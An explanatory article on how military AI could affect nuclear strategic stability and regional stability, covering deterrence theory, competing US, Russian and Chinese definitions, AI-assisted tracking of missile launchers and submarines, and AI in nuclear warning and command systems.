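# Military AI, strategic stability and regional stability: the risks and why states rank them differently

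## What strategic stability, regional stability and military AI mean

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from sorting satellite images and planning supply convoys to guiding weapons. Governments and researchers have two kinds of worry about it. The first, which specialists discuss under the term "strategic stability", is that among states with nuclear weapons, better sensors, faster planning software or a faulty warning system could make a leader think that attacking is safer than waiting. The second, discussed under "regional stability", is that elsewhere, and between unequal neighbours, cheap drones and targeting software could make a conventional war easier to start or an insurgency harder to contain. Diplomats use both terms loosely, which causes some of the disagreement between governments about military AI.

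### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by threatening harm that would outweigh anything the attack could gain. *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) collects the main interpretations of what makes nuclear deterrence hold, and Michael Gerson's chapter starts from two American books of 1946. Bernard Brodie argued that atomic bombs chiefly threatened cities, and that the way to avert war was to be able to retaliate in kind. William Borden expected attackers to strike the other side's nuclear forces instead, destroying its means of retaliation before it could use them. Strategists now call this a counterforce attack.

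Borden's point explains why deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, rather than on the size of an arsenal alone. In 1951 the United States had 428 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union 25, yet American officials feared a surprise attack because a raid on a small number of air bases might have crippled the bomber force. In 1957 the Gaither Committee, which reported to President Eisenhower, wanted perhaps 500 bombers to be able to get away within the warning time. Later remedies included keeping some bombers always in the air, putting quick-launching missiles in hardened silos, and sending missiles to sea in submarines. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, argued that submarines would "gain time to think in periods of tension", since nobody would have to fire on a doubtful warning for fear of losing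 the missiles. He was competing with the Air Force for money when he wrote this, but the argument has lasted beyond that dispute.

Stability requires both sides to be safe, not just one. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, compared two powers with vulnerable forces to gunfighters in a Western, each of whom can survive only by drawing first. The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory on this comparison. He wrote in 1958 that the balance is stable when neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back. This leads to an odd ranking of weapons, in which a missile that can hit only cities is "good" because firing it first gains nothing, while an accurate missile that can destroy silos is "bad".

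Gerson adds a caution. American analysts assumed that Soviet leaders reasoned as they did, and they had little evidence for it.

### Crisis stability and arms race stability

In its narrow sense, strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for new arms. Crisis stability is the part that concerns the incentive to strike first during a confrontation. Schelling and Morton Halperin opened *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) by arguing that the worst feature of the strategic weapons of their day was the advantage those weapons might give to whichever side began a war. Even if both leaders would prefer peace, either may fire first because he expects the other to.

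Arms race stability concerns the incentive to build up forces in peacetime. James Acton, writing in Colby and Gerson's volume, defines an arms race as unstable when a state adds or improves nuclear weapons because it fears that its opponent would gain by using nuclear weapons first in a future crisis. Schelling and Halperin's remedy for both arms race and crisis instability was to limit the two arsenals in a way that left each side confident of its second strike. They thought arms control rested on a common interest "even between potential enemies", a phrase Robert Jervis quotes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. Senators found this hard to accept when Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told them he was pleased that the Soviets were building invulnerable forces too. He answered that Moscow would think of attacking only if it feared an attack on its own vulnerable weapons.

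The two governments wrote this reasoning into the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990). For crisis stability, they agreed that future talks would aim to remove incentives for a nuclear first strike, favour weapons likely to survive an attack, and reduce the number of warheads on each missile or other delivery vehicle. If one missile carries ten warheads, an attacker can destroy all ten with one or two of its own, so striking first gives an advantage even when both sides start with equal totals. For arms race stability, the two sides promised to tell each other at the start of every year what changes in numbers they planned, so that neither had to build weapons based on a guess about the other's plans. They also linked missile defence to offensive weapons. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the missiles an enemy had left after losing most of them.

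### The incentive to pre-empt as an inequality

The logic of crisis stability fits on one line. Suppose a leader believes that the other side will attack with probability p. Striking first costs the leader's country F, most of it from whatever retaliation the enemy can still mount. Absorbing the enemy's first strike costs S. If the leader waits and no attack comes, the cost is zero, so waiting costs p × S on average. Striking first looks better when p × S is greater than F, or in other words when

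p > F/S

If S is 100 and F is 60, striking first looks better only when the leader puts the chance of an attack above 0.6. If F falls to 20, the threshold drops to 0.2. For a leader who puts the chance at 0.3, the expected loss from waiting is 30. That is less than 60 but more than 20, so the leader waits when F is 60 and strikes when F is 20, even though the enemy's intentions have not changed.

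Second-strike forces matter so much because they keep F close to S, and when the two are equal, no probability short of certainty can justify going first. If one country lowers its own F and its rival notices, the rival has reason to expect an attack and prepare for one, and those preparations raise p for the first country. Software could lower F by finding hidden missile launchers, or raise p by mistaking a flock of birds for a bomber.

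The model leaves out a good deal. F already includes the damage from retaliation, so retaliation should not be counted again as a separate restraint. The result therefore depends on an estimate of how many enemy weapons would survive, and no such estimate has been tested in war. F is also an average. An F of 20 could mean a certain loss of 20, or a four-in-five chance of losing nothing and a one-in-five chance of losing 100. The inequality treats these as equivalent, but a sane leader might well not. There is also no record of nuclear crises long enough to measure p from.

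The inequality also leaves out politics, since it starts in the middle of a crisis and cannot explain how the two states got there. Acton points out that Schelling never called the fear of surprise attack the main cause of nuclear war, only something that could push an already strained relationship into war. Cold War analysts built much larger models of the same kind. They included the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles, but left out emotion, bad advice and misperception because they could not quantify them. Glenn Kent and David Thaler called the part of strategic stability that depends only on force posture "first-strike stability". Some critics have dismissed strategic stability altogether because the models are weak. Acton rightly thinks this goes too far, because the inequality can show whether a new weapon strengthens or weakens the incentive to strike first, even if it cannot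 predict a war.

Finally, real leaders have more than the model's two choices. They can signal restraint by calling bombers home or letting the other side see that no attack is under way, which lowers the rival's p and therefore their own. They can also raise the risk deliberately. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, recalls that Schelling, the theorist of stability, sent President Kennedy a memo during the Berlin crisis of 1961 that treated nuclear detonations as bargaining moves, to be judged by the risk they conveyed and not by the targets they destroyed. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, called this "a mug's game" because sooner or later one side would decide to use the advantages of a first strike. Acton considers limited nuclear use to frighten an opponent much more likely than an all-out disarming strike. States do not always want stability, because a government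 that hopes to coerce a rival may prefer some risk.

### Wider uses in Moscow and Beijing

Governments have never agreed on the narrow meaning of strategic stability. According to Acton, Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the New START arms treaty negotiations, distinguished three uses of the term. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. A broader one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest is a region or world where states live in harmony. American documents mostly use the narrowest meaning.

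Russian officials use "strategic stability" more broadly. Russia's 2010 Military Doctrine includes the term without defining it, as the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, notes in *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025). Acton compares the official usage to "diplomatic spackling paste". But the narrow meaning is also familiar in Moscow. *Nuclear Doctrine and Strategic Stability*, written by an analyst for the Russian International Affairs Council, gives the "classical definition" as a relationship that removes incentives for a nuclear first strike.

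In June 2016 Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement that rejected the classical, purely military and nuclear definition of strategic stability as too narrow. The statement, which the United Nations circulated in French as *Lettre datée du 8 juillet 2016, adressée au Secrétaire général* (2016), described strategic stability as a condition of international relations. Politically, states should obey the UN Charter on the use of force and stay out of one another's internal politics. Militarily, they should keep their forces to the minimum that national security requires and avoid enlarging alliances in ways that others would see as a threat. By this definition, NATO can damage strategic stability by admitting a new member, even if every second-strike force remains intact.

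The two governments applied the wide meaning at length in May 2025, in a statement that the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, issued as *Note Verbale dated 15 May 2025* (2025). They objected to alliances expanding towards the borders of nuclear powers, to the American "Golden Dome" missile defence plan, to weapons in space, and to AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. Some of these objections restate the old theory. China and Russia argue that precise conventional missiles could disarm a nuclear state and that interceptors could then stop its weakened retaliation, which in effect means that F is falling for Washington. Other objections concern political influence. Military AI appears in one sentence, as a subject for further cooperation, and not in the long list of dangers.

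Much Chinese writing treats balance and symmetry as essential to strategic stability, and on that view the theory does not transfer directly to two powers as unequal as China and the United States. The phrase nevertheless became the motto of the summit between Xi and Donald Trump in May 2026. In *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang said that to China it meant cooperation as the mainstay, competition within limits, manageable differences, lasting peace, and respect for each side's "core interests", a definition that leaves out first strikes. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they had agreed only on the words. For Washington the phrase often implies reducing risk between rivals, while for Beijing it includes American caution over Taiwan.

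The gap has practical consequences. New START, which capped American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 (OSW, 2026), and Washington has been trying to bring China into talks on what comes next. An article for the Pacific Forum, a policy institute, argues that the three governments would enter such talks with incompatible ideas of stability. When Moscow or Beijing complains that a technology harms strategic stability, the complaint may concern a disarming strike or it may concern alliances and status, and the evidence needed to assess it differs in each case.

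### Regional stability

Regional stability means a low risk of war or state breakdown among the countries of one region, whether or not any of them has nuclear weapons. It depends on the balance of conventional forces, on disputed borders, and on whether governments can control their own territory. A region can become unstable even while strategic stability in the narrow sense holds.

In spring 2026, for example, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and announced their relationship of strategic stability while shipping through the Strait of Hormuz had still not returned to normal after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Days later, Xi and Putin accused the United States and Israel of breaking international law, as Internazionale reported in *Xi and Putin unite to criticise US* (2026). The accusation was diplomatic, and the war brought no public sign that Washington, Moscow or Beijing feared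 a disarming strike from one of the others. Safety at the nuclear level might even encourage war below it, which scholars call the stability–instability paradox. Schelling recalled that some Cold War analysts feared "too much stability", because a Soviet Union sure that America would not risk nuclear war might feel free to invade Western Europe.

A region can also be calm while the nuclear balance is dangerous. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, protested against American bombers flying over the Arctic with nuclear weapons aboard. He said that meteors and electronic disturbances showed up on Soviet radars too, and that if Soviet bombers took off in reply, the two formations might meet over the ice and each conclude that a real attack had begun. The Nordic countries lay close to those routes, but no quarrel among them threatened war.

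### Kinds of military AI and the place of NC3

AI is a loose term. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) uses it for any computational technique that lets machines solve complex problems that previously required human thinking. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, surveys how armed forces use or might use such techniques. The table regroups these uses by their effect on stability.

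| Kind of military AI | Typical tasks | Bearing on stability |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and surveillance | Searching images, sensor data and communications for patterns or threats | Strong: may expose nuclear forces and lower F, or improve warning and correct a mistaken p |
| Decision support | Gathering information, analysing targets, comparing plans | Strong: shapes a commander's estimate of p and the time available to question it |
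| Weapons | Letting drones and other systems operate without constant direction | Strong for regional stability; strategic effects mainly where the weapons threaten nuclear forces |
| Cyber operations | Defending networks or breaking into them | Strong where the target is a warning or command system |
| Logistics | Predicting breakdowns, routing convoys, allocating spare parts | Weak and indirect, through the readiness of forces |

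A single system can fall into more than one of these categories. A program that spots a vehicle in drone footage does surveillance. If it also ranks the vehicle as a target, it supports a decision, and aboard an armed drone it becomes part of a weapon. Logistics software is among the least relevant to stability, along with the training simulators and personnel tools that Persi Paoli and colleagues also list. But an army that can mobilise faster may alarm its neighbours, and support systems can become targets in a war, as front-line systems do.

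The most sensitive area for military AI is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which covers the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the command posts where leaders and officers judge the warning, and the links that carry orders to the forces. Surveillance software can supply it with data, decision-support software can run inside it, and cyber operations can damage it from outside. Persi Paoli and colleagues observe that most of the debate about AI and nuclear weapons concerns NC3, and that secrecy makes any detailed discussion partly speculative. Several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans to bring AI into nuclear decision-making. These declarations cover less than they may seem to, because a state could keep to one and still use AI to hunt for a rival's submarines, which would give the rival more reason to fear a first strike.

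Countries also differ over what counts as military. Some confine their armed forces largely to defence and combat. In others, soldiers also help to police cities, guard borders, fight organised crime or deliver disaster relief. In those countries, a camera network that tracks smugglers may count as military AI. Such a network affects regional stability, and a government facing gangs or insurgents has good reason to care more about that than about strategic stability.

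### From autonomous weapons to military AI as a whole

For most of the past decade, diplomats discussed only one part of this field, autonomous weapons, which once activated can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A group of government experts has led the work since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty. The group deals mainly with international humanitarian law, the rules on how parties may fight, and asks what human control over a weapon the law requires. Its members still disagree about which weapons they are discussing. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description, while most states wanted to remove it so that the talks would cover weapons that injure people or damage property. The discussion doesn't cover image-analysis programs or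 planning tools, however much they might affect a crisis.

Since 2023, a series of summits on responsible military AI and a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024 have widened the subject to uses well beyond weapons. Bruun and colleagues judge that much of the new discussion remains exploratory, with governments still agreeing on terms and listing concerns. The older forum, the expert group on autonomous weapons, has kept important backers. In their May 2025 statement, China and Russia named it as the main multilateral venue for their cooperation on military AI.

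## Whether AI can expose nuclear forces to a first strike

States protect nuclear weapons by burying them in hardened silos, by hiding them, and by owning more than an enemy could destroy. AI mainly threatens their ability to hide them. The argument is that software can combine data from satellites, radar, intercepted signals and undersea sensors well enough to locate missile trucks and submarines, and that an attacker could then destroy them before they moved or fired. Rivals who expect this lose confidence in their ability to retaliate and adopt riskier postures, such as preparing to launch on warning of an attack. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, set out this worry in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021). States can fear such tracking even if it never works, so claims about the fear and claims about the technology need separate evidence.

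The best-known argument that nuclear forces are becoming more vulnerable predates today's AI systems. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that accurate missiles had made hardening much less effective and that better sensors were starting to do the same to concealment. According to their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had roughly a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and roughly a 90% chance by 2017. AI adds little to the threat to silos, because they don't move and rivals already know where they are.

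Lieber and Press have weaker evidence on concealment. They note that the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and they list what Washington has acquired since, including better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing. The search tools have clearly improved, but it is uncertain whether they would find nearly every launcher of a large country that has prepared to hide them, and Lieber and Press themselves call finding mobile forces a major challenge. They nevertheless concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

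### Finding and hitting mobile launchers

Russia and China carry many of their long-range missiles on heavy trucks that drive between hiding places. To destroy one, an attacker has to find the truck, distinguish it from ordinary trucks and decoys, track it, and hit it before it has gone far. As early as the late 1980s, an American research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missiles.

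AI helps most in recognising the launcher. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment called this in many ways a proven application, in a March 2026 interview that he and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. American agencies probably collect more images and intercepts than their analysts can review, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which supplies pictures for training the software. Software could also shrink the area an attacker would have to search, and therefore bombard. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), published by the RAND Corporation, still described target recognition and the merging of sensor data as "forbiddingly difficult". Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so this is now less of an obstacle.

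The launcher's movement during the missile's flight is harder to overcome. Even if the attacker knows exactly where a launcher is at the moment of firing, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres ten minutes later. After thirty minutes the circle is nine times as large. Geist and Lohn used a RAND model to estimate how many weapons would cover the possible positions. With a ten-minute flight from a submarine, one launcher would take three of the large American W88 warheads (475 kilotons each) or five of the smaller W76 (100 kilotons each). One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if fired from close by. Even conventional weapons might be enough if fired from a few minutes' flight away.

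The attacker therefore has to move forces close to the launchers, where the other side is likely to notice them, or build a missile that can recognise a moving truck and steer towards it in the last seconds. AI could help with that guidance, and if it worked, the whole calculation would no longer hold. Without such guidance, Geist and Lohn expected each chance to strike to last only minutes, which would put pressure on the attacker to act quickly and on the defender to fire first.

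The defender can also make tracking harder with cheap countermeasures. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) examines whether a proposed American system of radar satellites could continuously follow China's DF-31 missiles. Li thought the missiles' survival was not guaranteed, given the size of the American arsenal, but he doubted that the radar could keep track of them if China took fairly simple countermeasures. Lalwani's examples of countermeasures are nets over roads, dummy vehicles, and short moves at night or under cloud. Such moves are less effective against radar satellites, which work in the dark and through cloud. In a war, the defender could also attack the satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage.

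Decoys can make the number of warheads a constraint again. At three W88s per target, an attack on 40 launchers takes 120 warheads. If the defender adds 160 decoys that the attacker can't tell from real launchers, the same attack takes 600. Better recognition software would reduce that number, so the outcome depends on whether a convincing decoy costs less than the means of identifying it.

### Finding and following submarines

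Radar and most light do not travel far through seawater, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Modern missile submarines are very quiet, and in 2009 a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) divides the hunt into search and detection, localisation, identification and tracking, and each stage adds its own errors.

No algorithm removes the trade-off between false alarms and missed submarines. A sonar system compares the sounds it picks up with background noise thousands or even millions of times an hour. If it makes a million comparisons an hour and wrongly reports a submarine in one of every ten thousand, the crew gets a hundred false alarms an hour. The operators can raise the detection threshold to reduce false alarms, but then they miss quiet submarines. Better software improves the trade-off, but it cannot recover a signal that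 the ocean has scrambled or drowned out.

A detection may also be imprecise. Finabel (2026), a European army cooperation body, reports that fixed listening arrays such as the American SOSUS network could at best place a submarine within a radius of about 97 kilometres. Aircraft then have to search a circle of about 30,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Belgium, with buoys and magnetic detectors.

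Stefanick models a submarine search using assumptions that deliberately favour the hunters. Ten American attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. Each hunter moves at 10 kilometres an hour, detects with certainty anything within 10 kilometres, and never raises a false alarm. The hunters know which fifth of the area each target is in, and nobody interferes with them. If the targets stood still, a systematic sweep would find all five in 63 days. A moving target can enter water the hunters have already swept, so the chance of finding it within t days is roughly 1 − e^(−t/63), which never reaches 1. The chance of finding all five is about 10% after 60 days and 77% after 180. Even these figures overstate the attacker's prospects, because finding the fifth submarine in the sixth month is of little use unless the hunters are still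 tracking the other four.

The alternative is to follow each submarine from the day it leaves port. During parts of the Cold War, according to Lieber and Press, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. Soviet boats were noisy then and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Trailing submarines with small underwater drones might cost less, but a small drone can't keep up for long and has to hand over to another. Stefanick assumes that drones could signal to each other over 10 kilometres, though signals that carry that far would already be too loud to be safely secret. Covering a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres would then take about 100,000 drones on station at once, with many more in transit or under repair.

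Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, surveyed the technologies that analysts most often cite as ways to find submarines and found only one that would help, the use of AI to process passive sonar. He judges the gain "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". In an earlier account of the work, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he rejects quantum sensors and new acoustic sensors because they do not address what limits detection, and satellites and lasers because they would need advances far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future. Stefanick adds that neural networks for sonar still do worse when the signal is faint compared with the noise, the condition that matters most with a quiet submarine. Both men rely on published research, and a navy with a much better method would keep it secret.

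Geography makes the risk unequal. American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in, while Russian and Chinese ones mostly stay in seas near home, where their own aircraft, mines and attack submarines protect them. A country can install and maintain new sensors more easily near home than off a distant enemy's coast, so Stefanick expects them to help the defender first. China is already building such a network, which Graham and Singer describe in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* as five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space, across the western Pacific. They see it as a threat to American and allied submarines there. By Stefanick's reasoning, it would also protect China's missile submarines by exposing the boats sent to trail them, but it would do much less against American missile submarines far out in the Pacific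 or in the Atlantic.

### Deception and the limits of more data

In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the head of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the earth's surface. That period has passed, and the prediction has not come true. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argued in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that such forecasts fail for reasons that faster computers will not fix. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025) sets out Geist's reasoning.

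Locating nuclear launchers from sensor data is difficult partly because the data can be wrong. Sensors break, and enemies plant false information. To decide which reports to discount, an analyst needs a theory of the enemy's behaviour, but the enemy has also had a chance to corrupt any theory drawn from the reports themselves. The task is also difficult because of the computation it requires. Many arrangements of launchers and decoys can fit the same sensor readings. More readings rule some of them out, but the work of checking every reading against the others can grow faster than any available computer can handle.

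Lin points out that this second result holds for the worst case. An ordinary case may be manageable, and approximate answers often take far less computing. This objection is fair if a general wants to know where most of the enemy's tanks are. It helps less with a disarming strike, because if an approximate answer misses three launchers out of 40, the attacker lacks the locations it most needs.

Geist also expects AI to make deception more effective. He writes of "fog-of-war machines", which Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes as systems that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. The defender knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test tricks against them in simulation. At sea, deception can be as simple as playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

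Researchers have made image recognition software assign pictures to any category they chose by altering the pictures too slightly for a human to notice. Geist and Lohn note that an attacker can do this without access to the system. Experts at RAND's 2017 workshops disagreed on this point. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a leading expert on networks that generate fake images, thought that states would always be able to fool such a system.

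Altering the pixels of a photograph is easier than disguising a missile truck from radar, heat sensors and radio intercepts all at once. The defender also can't know whether its disguise works against software it has never seen. Deception gives an attacker good reason to doubt its information, but the defender can rely on it less than the theory suggests. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, take a similar view of the field as a whole, and think a combination of new technologies could make continuous tracking possible, while some of the same technologies offer defenders new ways to deceive, communicate and warn.

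### What a large lead in AI might change

These countermeasures assume that the defender has the time and money to adopt them. Pimpale (2026) disputes this in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but unaffordable, and that AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s. If AI does most of the engineering, the leading country could build military hardware at a tenth of today's cost while its rival still pays full price. The leading country could then afford fleets of radar and laser satellites to find submarines and launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any surviving missiles.

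The cost estimate looks optimistic. Pimpale relies on the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development makes up 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales 21–22%. If AI eliminated both, hardware would still cost 31–51% of what it does now. To reach a tenth of the current cost, production costs would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale answers that engineering labour accounts for much of the price of parts too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

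Pimpale's submarine argument also conflicts with the technical studies. He relies on radar that detects the wakes of moving submarines and on lasers that reach 200 metres down. Stefanick accepts that radar can detect surface effects in some conditions, but finds no available evidence that it can reliably track missile submarines that stay deep and slow. Pimpale concedes that satellites would give only temporary positions and that drones would have to follow the submarines. Cheaper drones would still have to signal to each other without being overheard. His argument is stronger for missile trucks, where satellites are already useful and money is more of the obstacle.

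Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI is unlikely to break deterrence, but they are highly uncertain about a scenario in which AI advances too fast for rivals to respond. Even then, some defences would remain available, such as hanging nets over roads, because they don't require advanced AI.

### How many weapons would survive

An attacker needs to destroy nearly every launcher, which is hard to do. If a country has n launchers and the attacker destroys each with probability p, independently of the others, then on average n × (1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is pⁿ.

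| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 40 | 0.90 | 4 | 1.5% |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 400 | 0.98 | 8 | 0.03% |

A weapon system that works nine times out of ten would be excellent by ordinary military standards, but against 40 launchers it would almost certainly leave at least one intact. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 40, the attacker would need a probability of destroying each launcher, p, of about 0.997. Against 400 launchers, p would have to be about 0.9997. Each launcher's destruction also depends on several steps, and p is the product of their probabilities. If detection, identification, tracking and the strike each succeed with probability 0.98, p is only 0.92, and the chance of destroying all 40 launchers is 4%, compared with 45% if p were 0.98.

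The assumption of independence is wrong in practice, because the same things affect many launchers at once. A cyberattack may delay every crew's orders, or the software may have learned a habit that all the crews share. Conversely, one good decoy design can fool the software everywhere, and a single warning can send the whole force out of its garrisons. If the tracking system works perfectly half the time, so that the attacker destroys everything, and works badly the other half, with p at 0.8, the average p is still 0.90 and the average number of survivors is still 4. But the chance that none survives rises from 1.5% to about 50%.

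So the reassuring figure of 1.5% depends heavily on an assumption that nobody can check. AI may make the problem worse, because one program analysing all the data will tend to be right or wrong about many launchers together. The attacker still could not be confident, because it would not know beforehand whether it was in the bad half of cases, where eight launchers survive on average.

Small arsenals are more vulnerable. If a country has ten launchers, an attacker with a 0.90 chance of destroying each one already has about one chance in three of destroying them all, and missile defences might stop any missiles that survived. Lieber and Press expect technology to widen the gap between strong nuclear powers, which can keep their forces safe, and weaker ones, which will struggle to. As Geist and Lohn describe it, Washington wants to be able to track the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power,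 but Russia and China fear that the technology will mature into a threat to their own.

According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Unlike a country that relies on missile trucks alone, a country with submarines at sea could lose every truck and still retaliate with devastating force.

### Fear without the capability

If a first strike has a 45% chance of destroying every missile, as in the table, the attacker still faces a 55% chance that at least one nuclear missile comes back, which ought to deter any sane government. But the defender faces nearly an even chance of losing its whole force. A capability far too weak for the attacker to use can therefore still frighten the defender, and under the pre-emption inequality, a leader who expects to lose the force has more reason to fire early.

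Uncertainty about whether a tracking system works makes the problem worse. No state can rehearse a strike on all of a rival's submarines and launchers, so an attacker can't be sure that its system is reliable. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept an AI system's report that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. But the defender can't observe the system, and cautious planners tend to assume that it works. Geist and Lohn concluded that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. Participants in RAND's workshops agreed that the riskiest time comes just after a new capability appears, before anyone understands its limits.

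Some evidence suggests that governments have acted on such fears. Around 2000, Russian leaders thought they could keep their nuclear forces safe by relying on mobile missiles and scrapping their large silo-based ones. Geist and Lohn report that worry about American tracking seems to have changed their minds. Russia went back to building a heavy silo-based missile, the Sarmat, and leaned towards launching during an attack rather than after it. It also developed the long-range nuclear torpedo now called Poseidon, which would steer itself past American defences.

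AI was at most part of the reason for Russia's changes. Russian planners also feared American missile defences and precise conventional weapons, and no public document separates these motives. Still, Russia made the changes while its mobile missiles were, by most technical accounts, very hard to find. Geist and Lohn compare this with missile defence, which fed an arms race even though it did not work as its supporters hoped.

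Some strategists are less worried because they think even a vulnerable arsenal deters, since a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to stop an attack. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, NIDS, places this view at the "optimistic" end of the debate. The table gives it some support, since an attacker would be reckless to act on anything listed there. But the argument is about an attacker's caution, and the Russian government made its decisions as a defender.

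## AI in nuclear warning and command

In a crisis, a leader relies heavily on a warning system to estimate the chance that the other side is attacking. If the leader's missiles are in silos that an enemy can destroy, the leader may have only minutes to decide whether a warning is genuine. Some states therefore keep the option of launching on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any enemy warhead has exploded. If the report is wrong, the launch starts a nuclear war by mistake. States could use AI at any point between the sensor and the missile, and its effect on this danger depends greatly on where they use it.

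### From the sensor to the launch

In the American system, satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight. Officers at a warning centre compare the reports and judge whether they show an attack. If the officers can't rule one out, commanders brief the president, who chooses among prepared options or waits. An order then passes down a chain of officers, who check that it is authentic before the crews fire. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and much less if a submarine fires it from close by. Other governments disclose less, but Herbert Lin finds in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that in every known case a national leader makes the decision and a human chain of command passes it on.

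| Step | Task | Possible use of AI | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Detect heat, radar echoes and other signs of a launch | Separate missiles from clouds, birds and debris | Filters data |
| Warning assessment | Compare the sensors and judge whether an attack is under way | Merge the reports and estimate the chance of an attack | Filters data, or recommends if it gives a verdict |
| Advice to the leader | Set out options and their likely results | Rank the options and predict the enemy's reply | Recommends |
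| Order | Authenticate the order and send it to the forces | Recognise authorised people, spot intruders, route messages around damage | Filters data |
| Launch | Carry out the order | Fire without a human order | Launches |

Lin notes that nobody outside government knows how any particular state uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command. There are some indications for the United States. Its early-warning systems are already semi-automated, as Agahi notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), so AI would change how machines process, verify and present information that they already handle. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it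 helps interpret vast amounts of data.

Scharre and Depp (2026) give a calmer picture in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They think nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although the Pentagon is still adopting AI in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. Both accounts may be right, since Strategic Command analyses a lot of data that is not directly used in launch decisions.

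The boundary of NC3 is also becoming less clear. A 2022 Pentagon strategy aimed to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed services in one network, with AI helping to "make sense" of the incoming data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 into this network. Software built for conventional war could then influence the information that reaches nuclear commanders.

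### Filtering, recommending and launching

Filtering software leaves the judgement to officers but limits the information they can judge. If a program removes radar echoes that it classes as birds, the crew gets fewer false alarms, but a missile that it misclassifies as a bird never appears on the screen. A recommendation goes further by attaching a conclusion to the data. In practice, presenting data and recommending a conclusion can be hard to separate. A display that reads "probability of attack: 97%" formally only presents data, but few officers would treat it as a neutral fact.

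Lin considers a use of AI less risky if mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output, they can check it against a known right answer, and the rest of the system still works when the AI fails. Software that predicts which parts of a missile will wear out does well on these criteria, as does software that plans a cruise missile's route years before any war. A program that merges live sensor data during a suspected attack does badly on nearly all of them.

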